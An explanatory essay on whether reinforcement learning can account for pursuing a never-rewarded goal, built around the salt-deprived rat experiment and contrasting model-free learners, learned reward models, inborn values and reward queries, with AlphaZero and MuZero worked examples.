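# Can reinforcement learning explain the pursuit of a goal that was never rewarded?

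## How a reinforcement learner comes to know what is rewarding

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats with a metal lever that appeared just before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave the rats injections that imitate a sodium shortage, which none of them had experienced before. When the lever next appeared, this time without the salt water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it, although they had only ever found water that salty disgusting.

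Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, whether an animal or a program, can learn what to do from reward and punishment. Neuroscientists use it to model animals, and engineers use it to train machines. The usual explanation is that an agent seeks an outcome because it has brought reward before. But for these rats, very salty water was a never-rewarded goal, which is an outcome that a learner pursues although it has never brought that learner reward. Whether reinforcement learning can explain such a pursuit depends on how the learner comes to know which outcomes are rewarding, and that varies with the learner's design.

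### States, rewards and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent receives a representation of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. According to the introductory chapter, the agent's sole objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

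Most of what follows uses a small example in which a lever comes out of a wall and, one step later, a rat tastes something. The lever is one state and the taste is another. The rat can approach the lever or back away, but the taste arrives regardless, so the procedure is Pavlovian. In an instrumental procedure, the taste would depend on the rat's action, such as pressing the lever. In this example, sugar gives a reward of +1 and very salty water gives a reward of −1.

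The reward function is the rule behind those numbers. It determines how much reward an outcome yields, given the state of the world and, for an animal, the state of its body. For salt, it might give −1 when a rat has enough sodium and +1 when the rat lacks it. Running short of sodium changes an input to the function, the state of the rat's body, but not the function itself.

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the same textbook defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will. A rat's muscles, its sense organs and the computation of its reward are then part of its environment, even when they are inside its body. Sutton and Barto add that an agent may still know quite a bit about how its rewards are produced. The theory therefore does not specify how much of the reward function a learner knows, or where that knowledge comes from.

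Value is a forecast of reward. The value of a state or action is the total future reward that the learner expects from it, discounted for delay. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the discounted total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The lever in the example yields no reward of its own, since the metal tastes of nothing much, but if salt always follows it one step later its value is −1. Suppose now that a lamp always lights one step before the lever comes out. With γ at 0.9, the lamp has a value of −0.9, because the salt is one step further off. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe the estimation of this quantity as the core problem of reinforcement learning. It is also where reward enters as the teacher. "Without rewards there could be no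 values", as Sutton and Barto put it.

### Learning values directly from reward

The best-known way to estimate values is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps a number V for each state. When it moves from a state s to a next state s′ and receives reward r on the way, it corrects the number for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate, V(s), and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects in one update.

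In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the lever's value starts at 0. The lever comes out and salt follows, so r is −1. Nothing comes after the taste, so V(s′) is 0. The error is −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −1, and the lever's value moves from 0 to −0.5. It falls to −0.75 after a second pairing and −0.875 after a third, approaching −1. Robinson and Berridge gave their rats at least 50 training pairings, by which point this learner's estimate would be very close to −1.

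The lamp gets its value less directly. No reward arrives between the lamp and the lever, so the learner corrects the lamp's value using its current estimate of the lever's value. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the learner update a value before the final outcome is known. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates it with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home but, after 25 minutes in a traffic jam, expects to need 25 more. She can raise her estimate for the whole trip to 50 minutes before she gets home. The estimates used in bootstrapping come from earlier rewards or from the arbitrary values the learner started with, so everything it has learned about value comes from rewards it received.

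Temporal-difference learning in this form is model-free reinforcement learning. It stores values or action tendencies from past reward and does not predict what will happen next. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call the stored numbers cached values and stress that they are no longer connected to any particular outcome. The lever's −1 might stand for salt, bitterness or a mild shock. If the rat's body changes so that salt would now be welcome, the number does not show that the lever should be reconsidered.

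### Planning with a learned model

A model-based learner does predict what will happen next, and works out values from those predictions when it needs them. Its knowledge has two parts, which Daw, Niv and Dayan write down separately. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that state s′ will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s) gives the probability of reward in a state s at which the trial ends. The value Q of an action then comes from looking ahead:

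Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the states that might come next, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ available in each of them. At the end of the trial no actions remain, so the value is R(s).

In one example, a hungry rat must press a lever and then put its head into a food tray to get a pellet. The planner works backwards from the pellet. Eating it is worth 1, so entering the tray after a press is worth 1, and so pressing is worth 1. Entering the tray without a press leads to no food and is worth 0.

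Suppose an experimenter now lets the rat eat its fill of these pellets, or makes it ill after eating them. Once R for the pellet has dropped to 0, the same calculation gives 0 for pressing, even though the rat has not pressed again. A cached value for pressing would remain at 1. To find out which kind of value the rat is using, researchers run an extinction test, in which they withhold the outcome so that the rat can learn nothing new about its worth. Revaluation is a change in how an animal treats a cue or action after the worth of its outcome has changed. After moderate training, rats show revaluation by pressing less. After long training with one lever and one food, they tend to keep pressing, but equally long training with two actions and two foods leaves them sensitive to the change. Daw and colleagues conclude that animals have both systems and use whichever is more certain at the time.

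These results are good evidence that rats plan. Planning explains how the pellet's lower worth affects lever pressing, but not how the rat found out that the pellet was worth less. In the model of Daw and colleagues, the planner estimates both the transition function T and the reward function R from experience, and it learns that an outcome has lost its worth by experiencing that outcome. Kool and colleagues likewise describe a world model made up of learned reward and transition functions. An estimate of the reward function fitted to the rewards received so far is a learned reward model, and a planner that relies on one is an ordinary model-based learner.

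Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe the planner's predictions as a tree of possible futures whose leaves are outcomes. The value of each outcome could come from memory, such as the memory of tasting salt while short of sodium. Psychologists call it incentive learning, or retasting, when an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

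Daw and colleagues interpret incentive learning differently. They suggest that the planner may already have the right estimate of the outcome's new value, and that tasting the outcome only makes the planner more certain of it, so that planning prevails over habit. They therefore predict that an animal whose caching system has been disabled should not need the taste. If they are right, retasting experiments provide less evidence about what the planner lacks than they seem to. But their proposal assumes that the animal had an estimate before tasting, and it is still unclear where that estimate came from.

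Alternatively, the learner may have access to the reward function and not need to estimate it. A chess program that contains the rules can score an imagined checkmate without ever having delivered one. In a reward query like this, the learner uses the true reward function to find out, before acting, what reward an imagined outcome would yield. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, Steven Byrnes (2020) argued that a learner could behave as the rats did if it can query the reward function, but not if it knows the function only from past rewards.

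### Three situations that are easy to confuse

The phrase "was never rewarded" can describe at least three different situations an agent might be in, and a theory has to explain very different things in each.

Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who drives home by habit and one evening has to pick up toilet paper. The driver may never have taken the road past the shop on the way home, but knows the streets and knows why the errand is worth running. Only the route is new, and the goal has already been rewarded, so an ordinary model-based learner can handle this case.

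The two-step task is a widely used test of planning in people. A player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise, and then chooses between two aliens who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare trips to the other planet and the player finds treasure there. A model-free learner will tend to choose that ship again, while a planner will switch to the other ship because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. People do some of each. The task separates the two strategies, but treasure is rewarding throughout, so success in the task is not evidence that a learner can pursue a goal that was never rewarded.

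The salt-cue rats had tasted salt before, but had never found it rewarding. They had learned that the lever predicted salt, but had never experienced salt when their bodies lacked sodium. As Dayan and Berridge put it, a tree of possible outcomes built from the rats' experience had no leaf for "nice saltiness", only nasty memories. They conclude that the rats must have predicted the outcome's identity, its saltiness, separately from how unpleasant it had been, and that something must then have connected that identity with the body's current state.

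Sodium depletion suits such an experiment better than hunger. An animal has often eaten until it was nearly full, so it may already have learned how rewarding food is when it is full. A well-fed laboratory rat has no comparable experience of sodium depletion.

Sometimes a learner has never met an outcome, so it has no memory of it and has to put together an idea of it from other things. Dayan and Berridge mention work by Barron, Dolan and Behrens in which people put a value on imagined foods. They also describe a walker who smells cooking from a nearby building and feels hungry without being able to tell what the dish is.

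This case need not be the hardest of the three. The walker has enjoyed many meals, so a learned reward model that generalises from food to food would predict a fairly high reward for the unknown dish. By contrast, the rat had only bad experiences of intense saltiness, so a model fitted to them would keep predicting disgust. Whether an outcome is unfamiliar therefore matters less than whether past rewards predict its value correctly. Researchers who show that an agent values a novel outcome also need to check whether it could have done so by generalising from outcomes that did reward it.

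### What each kind of evidence can show

The argument that past reward is not enough is a formal one. It shows that a certain kind of learner, given certain information, cannot produce a certain behaviour. It holds only for learners that meet its assumptions, and it cannot establish whether a rat is one of them.

We need animal experiments to answer this question. A persuasive experiment puts the animal in a bodily state it has never been in, tests it in extinction on the first encounter, and includes a control cue to rule out a general increase in activity. Results from Pavlovian and instrumental procedures need separate treatment because they do not obviously agree. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), a post that replaces his earlier one, compares the salt-cue result with an incentive-learning result that seems to contradict it.

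Behaviour alone is usually consistent with several mechanisms. Measures of brain activity can show where the cue and the bodily state have a joint effect, though a region may be active without being necessary. Surgery can sometimes show whether it is necessary. Dayan and Berridge cite work by Wirsig and Grill (1982) in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that many researchers associate with planning, still revalued what they had learned when they developed a salt appetite.

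Computational models can show whether a proposed mechanism would produce the behaviour, but only if they include a mechanism. One published model of the salt effect multiplies or otherwise transforms the cached value of a cue by a factor representing the body's state. It fits the change in behaviour well, but Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped build it, point out that it describes the result without explaining how the brain produces it.

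Researchers can in principle inspect every reward a trained artificial agent has received, which they cannot do for a rat. They can therefore use such an agent to prove that a given training method can produce the pursuit of a never-rewarded goal, though not that animals use the same method. Results from language models are harder to interpret because these models learn to predict a vast amount of human writing before any training by reward begins. That writing is full of people pursuing goals and explaining why, so a language model may have learned a goal from the text rather than from reward.

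## The argument that past reward is not enough

In November 2020 Byrnes, who studies motivation in the brain to help make AI safe, asked whether any standard machine-learning method could have done what the salt-cue rats did. He thought reinforcement learning could not. A reinforcement learner, as he described it, would have to nibble the lever by chance while short of salt, find this rewarding, and then do it again. The rats went to the lever without any such experience. They could not have been copying other rats, because they had never seen another rat near a lever. An inborn reflex to approach that lever could not explain their behavior either, because the link between the lever and salt was arbitrary and the rats had to learn it.

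A reader objected in the comments that a planner would manage easily. It would learn what leads to salt water, notice that its body was now short of salt, conclude that salt water had become rewarding, and act accordingly. Byrnes replied that the planner would have no basis for concluding this, because it had never observed a reward for salt in that state. He and the reader had different kinds of planner in mind. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, can query the reward of a hypothetical position because it has the rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn to predict rewards from the ones it has observed.

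After this exchange, Byrnes clarified in the post that his claim applies only to learners that know the reward function only from past rewards. These include all model-free methods and some model-based ones, such as MuZero.

Dayan and Berridge had published much the same argument six years earlier. In an appendix, they write the value of a situation s as V(s, m), where m is the body's motivational state, such as hunger or a lack of sodium. Temporal-difference learning adjusts this value only for the motivational state in which the rewards arrive. If that state then changes, the learning rule does not determine what the new value should be. They add that a planner can calculate the new value correctly if the brain can evaluate the outcome in the new state without further learning. An ordinary model-based learner would first have to learn what the outcome is worth in that state.

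Byrnes no longer recommends his 2020 post. In 2022 he listed six points he had got wrong or explained poorly, but still called the post correct in spirit. Most of them concerned brain anatomy and his explanation of the rats' behaviour. He also said he had not known about the experiments on incentive learning. In 2024 he marked the post as deprecated, saying that it had "some kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions". In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which replaced it, he still favours an inborn source for the rats' knowledge, but is more cautious about claiming that they had no relevant earlier experience. These corrections do not affect the logic of the original argument, because it does not depend on any claim about brains.

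### The argument in strict form

Two possible reward functions, A and B, differ only in the reward that very salty water gives a rat that is short of sodium, which is +1 under A and −1 under B. Under both, the water gives −1 to a rat with enough sodium, and being short of sodium is equally unpleasant.

Now imagine raising a learner under A, up to the moment when the lever appears on its first day of sodium depletion. Imagine raising an identical learner under B, with the same starting settings and in the same surroundings. Both start with the same history, so they choose the same action, or, if they choose at random, they choose with the same probabilities. The world responds to a given action in the same way. The reward is the same too, because A and B differ only about salt tasted during depletion, and neither learner has tasted that. The two histories therefore still match after one step,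 and by the same reasoning they match after every later step up to the test. If h is any history that a learner could have at that point, then

P(approach | h, A) = P(approach | h, B)

Under A the lever now predicts something good, so approaching it is correct, while under B it still predicts something bad, so keeping away is correct. If p is the shared probability that the learner approaches the lever, the learner is correct with probability p under A and 1 − p under B. These add up to 1, so they cannot both be above one half. For example, a learner that always approaches the lever is always right under A and always wrong under B.

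A model-free learner, a planner and even a learner of unlimited intelligence would each have the same history under reward function A as under B, so each would behave the same way under both. More training would not help unless the learner tasted salt while depleted of it. If a learner is right on the first trial, and would also have been right under the other reward function, then it has information that its past rewards did not give it.

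The proof assumes that the learner has no other evidence about the reward function, such as instructions, the sight of another rat enjoying salt, or the ability to make reward queries, and that the learner's design is the same under A and B. A rat may not meet the second condition, because natural selection shaped its learning and its tastes together. The procedure was also Pavlovian, so approaching the lever did not bring the rats any salt. "Correct" here can therefore only mean treating the lever as a sign of something good, and the argument assumes that a rat's approach reflects the value it expects.

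Computer scientists have found the same difficulty in machines. In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment always produces a reward, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. If the monitor is a human supervisor who goes home in the evening, the task stays the same after she leaves, but the agent no longer observes any reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go left, up or right. Going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which, so it cannot learn whether to go left, however many times it tries.

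Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem like this unsolvable, meaning that no single policy is best under all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. In the extreme case, which they call hopeless, any policy could be the best one, as in a task where the agent never sees a reward. Unlike the agent with the hidden treasure, the rats could have discovered the reward with one taste of salt, but the researchers tested them before they had that taste.

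### A worked example

Numbers show what particular learners would do. Suppose that salt follows the lever fifty times, with a reward of −1 each time, and that the step size α is 0.1. Starting from 0, the lever's value after n pairings is

V = −(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After fifty pairings, the first lever's value is about −0.995. Suppose also that a second lever has preceded sugar fifty times, with a reward of +1, so its value is about +0.995. The learner now becomes short of sodium for the first time, and a lever comes out.

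A model-free learner that does not record its bodily state still gives the salt lever a value of −0.995, so it avoids the lever. In an extinction test, each further appearance of the lever moves this value a tenth of the way towards 0, but never above it. If salt did follow the lever and now gave a reward of +1, the lever's value would become positive only after seven tastings.

A planner with a learned reward model estimates that salt follows the lever with probability 1 and that salt gives a reward of −0.995. It therefore values the lever at 1 × −0.995 = −0.995 and also avoids it. Planning would help only once the learner had tasted salt in its new bodily state.

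Including the state of the body in the input would improve the learner, because it could then keep separate entries for "salt lever, enough sodium" and "salt lever, short of sodium". Training has brought the first entry to −0.995, but the second is still at its starting value of 0 because the learner has never been short of sodium. The planner's estimate of the reward for salt during a shortage is also still 0, for the same reason. Both learners would stop avoiding the lever, but they would have no reason to approach it.

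| Learner | Salt lever, first depleted trial | Sugar lever, first depleted trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, body not recorded | −0.995 | +0.995 |
| Planner with learned reward model, body not recorded | −0.995 | +0.995 |
| Model-free, body recorded | 0 (untrained) | 0 (untrained) |
| Planner with learned reward model, body recorded | 0 (untrained) | 0 (untrained) |
| What the rats did | Approached | Approached |

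None of these learners matches the rats. A learner that records the state of the body makes a new error, because it loses what it learned about sugar. The rats did not lose this learning, since according to Dayan and Berridge they behaved the same way towards the sugar lever after the injections as before.

### Generalising from similar experience

The learners in the example store their knowledge in a table, where learning about one combination of cue and bodily state does not affect any other. Most learners generalise, so a reward that changes their prediction for one situation also changes their predictions for situations that they represent in a similar way. Their prediction for a situation can therefore move away from its starting value even if they have never been in it.

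The rats' closest experience to tasting salt while depleted was tasting the same salt when they had enough sodium, and they had found it horrible. Suppose a learner predicts reward by adding a number for the taste to a number for the state of the body. Training brings the number for salt close to −1 and the number for sugar close to +1. The number for depletion stays at 0 because the learner has never been depleted. On the first depleted trial, the learner correctly predicts +1 for sugar but wrongly predicts −1 for salt. Generalisation therefore corrects the learner's response to the sugar lever but makes it avoid the salt lever again.

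Generalisation could give the right answer if the rat had a different history. Let d stand for the shortage of sodium, from 0 for none to 1 for severe. Suppose the rat tasted very salty water at d = 0, for a reward of −1, and again when slightly short of sodium, at d = 0.2, for a reward of −0.6. A learner that fits a straight line to these two points predicts a reward of −1 + 2d. At d = 1 that is +1, so the learner would approach the lever on its first day of severe depletion, even though it had disliked salt both times.

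A more cautious learner might assume that a new case will resemble the nearest old one, predict −0.6 from the same two tastings, and stay away. The learners differ only in what they assume about the shape of the reward function. The two tastings are not enough to determine which assumption is correct, because a reward that rises to −0.6 and then stays there fits them as well as a straight line does. The proof therefore still holds, but a learner whose assumptions happen to suit its reward function can behave correctly in a situation it has never been in.

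Mohammedalamen and Bowling studied this kind of success in a simulated robot that waters houseplants. The robot earns +1 for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only at steps when it chooses to be monitored, and it loses 0.2 for each of those steps. Eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid can produce more than 10¹⁸ states, so the robot has to generalise. The researchers trained a neural network to predict rewards from those the robot had seen. The robot soon stopped choosing to be monitored and still watered the plants correctly. Another version, which treated every unseen reward as zero, kept choosing to be monitored all the time.

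They also report near-optimal behaviour in some environments that are formally unsolvable, because the network extended its predictions from states where the robot could see rewards to states where it could not. In other cases the network extrapolated the wrong rewards and the robot behaved badly. The researchers say that success depends on how the learner represents its situation, how well the network generalises and how regular the rewards are. The robot's task suits generalisation because a dry plant needs water whether or not anyone is monitoring. The salt task suits it much less, because the same taste has the opposite value once the body's state changes.

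Animals can also draw on experience with similar things. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes thirsty rats that worked harder for strong sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. They worked harder for very dilute sugar water even without that experience. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggested that dilute sugar water tastes to a rat much like plain water, which it has often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes therefore advises caution about any claim that a rat could not have worked something out from its earlier life. The proof cannot establish whether the salt-cue rats had ever been mildly short of sodium, which is a fact about their upbringing.

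### Optimism about the unfamiliar

A learner might also approach the lever because it expects good things from anything it has not tried. Programmers often build in this kind of optimism to make an agent explore. One method, which Kazemipour and colleagues take as their starting point, adds a bonus to the estimated reward for each action:

bonus = β / √N

Here N is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 after one attempt and about 0.14 after fifty. If the learner keeps a separate count of attempts for each bodily state, the salt lever is new on the first day of depletion, and a large enough bonus will make the learner approach it.

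But everything else is equally new, so an optimistic learner should also take a fresh interest in the sugar lever and in a control lever that has never predicted anything. Dayan and Berridge report that the rats changed their behaviour only towards the salt lever and typically ignored the control lever. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a similar failure in an artificial agent that can collect either a small coin or a large one, but can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent expects the same high reward from both coins and takes the small one because it can reach it in fewer steps.

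Byrnes replied to the reader that a planner in an unfamiliar bodily state might become less certain and explore more, but that the rats showed no sign of uncertainty and went for the lever with enthusiasm. Enthusiasm alone is weak evidence, since a curious animal would also approach a lever and sniff it. The control lever is better evidence, because curiosity should have drawn the rats to it too.

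A learner can also be pessimistic about unknown rewards. If an agent can never see a certain reward, N never grows for that reward, and an optimistic agent will keep seeking it forever. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm prevents this by assigning the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has still not seen after enough attempts. In their example, the agent stops trying to go left and settles for the gold bars. Mohammedalamen and Bowling make their robot cautious by training several reward models and choosing actions according to the ones that predict the least reward. A rat that assumed the worst about salt would have stayed away from the lever. The choice between optimism and pessimism is part of the learner's design, and the rats' past rewards did not favour either.

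### Values present from birth

Every learner has to start with some value, which was 0 in the worked example. Suppose instead that a rat is born with an estimate of +1 for drinking very salty water when short of sodium. Fifty tastings while the rat has enough sodium will leave this estimate unchanged if the rat records its bodily state, but will reduce it to −0.990 if the rat does not.

A planner that had this estimate from birth and could record its bodily state would behave as the rats did. It has learned that the lever leads to salt, so it looks up the estimate for salt in its present state and assigns the lever a value of +1. The control lever leads to nothing, so its value does not change.

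A model-free learner would not benefit from an inborn value in the same way, because that value belongs to the taste of salt. The lever can acquire it only when the taste follows the lever during depletion. This has not yet happened on the first depleted trial, so the lever's value in that state is still 0. The rat cannot be born with the right value for the lever, because the experimenter decides which lever comes before salt. To behave as the rats did, a learner needs to have learned that the lever leads to salt, and it needs another source for the fact that salt is good during a shortage.

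This case does not contradict the proof. A rat born with the +1 estimate would approach the lever just as eagerly under reward function B, where salt is still bad and approaching is a mistake. Real rats can rely on such an estimate because natural selection acted on ancestors for which salt was useful during a shortage. A commenter on the 2020 post similarly observed that the rats were drawn to a state they had never experienced but which resembled states that earlier generations had experienced. The information would then come from the survival of those ancestors, not from any reward the rat itself received.

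Instead of using an inborn estimate, rats might be able to make reward queries, or they might have an inborn circuit that responds to a learned expectation of salt, which is the explanation Byrnes now prefers. Dayan and Berridge call the rats' calculation model-based. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes objects that this label covers both a learned model of the world and inborn circuitry, which he considers completely different. The disagreement is partly about words. Neither side thinks a learned model of which events follow which would be enough without some way of valuing salt in the new state.

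### What the argument rules out

The argument is that past reward alone cannot lead a learner to pursue a never-rewarded goal both reliably and specifically. Reliable pursuit would require the learner to respond correctly under any reward function that fits its history. Specific pursuit would require the cue for that goal to become attractive without everything unfamiliar becoming attractive too.

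A single animal might still approach the lever by luck. A rat that chose at random would do so half the time, but the chance that ten such rats would all approach is only 1 in 1,024. Consistent behaviour across a group is therefore good evidence against random choice, but not against a shared bias. Rats of the same species probably generalise in similar ways and have similar attitudes to novelty, so the same bias could lead them all to approach the lever or all to stay away from it.

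Researchers can test for a shared bias by adding more cues. The control lever is evidence against a general attraction to novelty, and the sugar lever shows that the rats had not lost what they had learned. But neither lever predicted anything unpleasant. A rat that reversed all its dislikes whenever its body felt strange would have passed both tests and still approached the salt lever. To exclude that possibility, an experimenter would need a cue for another unpleasant taste, such as bitterness, that a sodium shortage does not make more useful.

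## Agents that can ask what an imagined outcome would be worth

The argument in the last section does not apply to a learner that can make reward queries. On its first day of sodium depletion, such a learner can find out what salt is now worth without tasting any. It does this in four steps:

1. It imagines an action or, in a Pavlovian procedure, an event such as the lever coming out.
2. It uses its model of the world to predict the outcome.
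3. It submits that outcome, together with the present state of its body, to the true reward function, which returns a number.
4. It repeats this for the other actions it could take and chooses the one with the highest number.

In the worked example, the planner had learned that salt follows the salt lever with probability 1. Under reward function A, a query about salt during a shortage returns +1, so the lever is worth 1 × 1 = +1. The calculation does not use the old estimate of −0.995. The sugar lever is still worth +1, and the control lever, which leads to nothing, is worth 0. The planner would treat all three levers as the rats did.

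Under reward function B, the same query returns −1, so the learner avoids the salt lever. It chooses correctly in both cases, unlike a learner that relies only on past reward or an inborn estimate.

### What a reward query requires

The learner's prediction must be in a form that the reward function accepts. A reward function for salt might take as input how salty the taste is and how much sodium the body has. If the learner predicts only "something unpleasant", the reward function can't evaluate that prediction.

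The agent must also be able to run the reward function on imagined input. A chess program that contains the rules can do this, but a program learning an Atari game usually cannot, because the game awards points only for what the player has actually done.

Finally, the learner's search has to reach the outcome, because the learner can only evaluate outcomes it has imagined. This is easy with the salt lever, where the salt comes one step later, but harder in chess, where checkmate may be twenty moves away.

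### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero meets all three requirements, at least near the end of a game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value, which is the expected result of the game from that position.

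Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. If the game is over there, AlphaZero makes the reward query by getting the score from the rules. Otherwise, the network estimates the position's value. AlphaZero averages these results for each move, and in a match it plays the move it has tried most often in its simulations.

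MuZero searches in much the same way, but without the rules of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with a model that MuZero learns from play. The model converts the board into a set of numbers called a hidden state. It takes a hidden state and a possible move and calculates the next hidden state and a predicted reward. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions better match the rewards MuZero has observed, the results that followed and the moves its search favored.

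MuZero uses the network's value, not a score from the rules, even when a simulated game has ended. Its search can continue past checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same result. MuZero is therefore an ordinary model-based learner, with a learned reward model in place of a reward query.

Giving MuZero the scoring rules would not be enough to change this, because the rules apply only to board positions and MuZero's hidden states are not board positions. Schrittwieser and colleagues do not require a hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the position. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, training penalises errors only in the predicted rewards, values and moves, so the model can be wrong about everything else.

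While the rules stay the same, the two programs are hard to tell apart by their play. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go it also kept pace when both programs searched for up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero can learn games without being given their rules, including 57 Atari games. Finding out which program can query the reward function requires changing what is rewarded.

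### Changing how the game is won

Suppose an engineer trains AlphaZero and MuZero on ordinary chess, then changes the game so that a player also wins immediately by moving the king to one of the four central squares. Neither program has ever won this way, and in ordinary chess a king in the middle of a crowded board is usually in danger. The engineer adds the new rule to those AlphaZero uses in its search, but MuZero has no such rules to update.

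White's king is now next to one of the middle squares. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that White has only two possible moves, which are to step into the middle or to capture a pawn. Suppose also that both networks make the same assessment, based on the old game:

| Move | Probability | Value (0 = loss, 1 = win) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Step into the middle | 0.05 | 0.25 |

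Each simulation tries the move with the highest score. Apart from a small correction, the formula that Schrittwieser and colleagues give is

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, or 0 if none have. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations so far, and n is the number that have tried the move.

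The search begins with the capture because the network strongly favours it. The untried step's score is 0.0625 × √N, where N is the number of simulations so far, so it rises slowly. After 144 simulations it reaches 0.75, just above the capture's score, and the search tries the step.

In AlphaZero's search, White has now won under the rules, so the search uses the result, 1, instead of the network's value of 0.25. The step keeps the higher score from then on, so it gets the remaining 656 of the 800 simulations and AlphaZero plays it. AlphaZero has therefore pursued a never-rewarded goal at its first opportunity.

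After 144 simulations, MuZero's search also tries the step, but the network estimates the result at 0.25. If the network's estimates for the positions that follow are similar, the step gets only about three of the 800 simulations, and MuZero captures the pawn instead. To learn that the step wins, MuZero would have to play it, or lose to an opponent who did, and then train on the result.

MuZero's model may also be least accurate for the moves that matter most under the new rule. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model is poor at evaluating ways of playing that were absent from its training. The search normally reduces this problem by favouring moves for which the model is more accurate. After a rule change, though, the best move may be one that MuZero has rarely played.

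### Where AlphaZero's advantage ends

AlphaZero would miss the same win if its network gave the step a probability of 1% instead of 5%, because the search would then need more than 2,000 simulations before trying the step even once. A commenter on Byrnes's 2020 post anticipated this problem. If a policy puts a very high probability on avoiding salt water, the commenter noted, a search guided by it might not explore enough to discover that salt water had become good, although such programs usually encourage exploration in some way.

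AlphaZero would also miss the win if the king were two steps from the middle. The game continues after the first step, so the rules return no score and AlphaZero has to use the network's value, as MuZero does. If that value is again 0.25, the first step gets about three simulations, which is too few to find the winning second step because the network assigns that step a low probability too.

Beyond the end of its search, AlphaZero therefore depends on past experience as much as a model-free learner does. Silver and colleagues trained the network to reduce (z − v)², the squared difference between a game's result z and the network's predicted value v. In this example, every z came from a game played under the old rules. The value of 0.25 is cached from those games, so changing the rule does not correct it.

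More search would help, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. A typical chess position offers about 35 moves, so one move and one reply can combine in more than 1,200 ways, too many for 800 simulations to cover. Discarding the network would remove the outdated values, but the network also keeps the search manageable. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program it defeated, examined 70 million.

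Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, measured how much an outdated network can impair a search. They trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 grid with two walls, each with a hole. They then moved the holes and tested the agents without retraining the network. When both holes had moved to the opposite side, standard AlphaZero performed poorly, and a fairly large increase in simulations hardly helped.

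The network still gave high values to the squares near the old holes. In the simulations the agent kept bumping into the wall there, which carried no penalty except lost time. With a discount factor of 0.95, 14 wasted steps only halve the value of a path, so the mistake was slow to disappear. Tamassia and Böhmer solved the problem by making the search greedier, keeping useful parts of earlier searches, and preventing a simulated path from returning to a square already visited. Without the last change, the agents scored close to zero however many simulations they ran.

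This is good evidence that outdated values can make a search fail even when the search uses correct information. But Tamassia and Böhmer changed the maze and kept the goal in the same corner. Experiments that give a trained agent a new reward function are a more direct test of whether it can take up a new goal.

For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for each chess variant they studied, including one without castling and one in which pawns can move sideways. They wanted to see how each variant plays when the players are strong, so they did not test how well a network trained on standard chess would play it. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, although the same algorithm can learn both games.

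### Could a brain make reward queries?

Byrnes gives three reasons for doubting that the rats' brains work this way.

His first reason is that the reward calculation is complex. An animal's reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones and on several brain regions beneath the cortex, whose calculations involve millions of neurons. Byrnes thinks a brain could learn to predict the results, but he considers it unrealistic for it to run this process, or a copy of it, on hypothetical cases.

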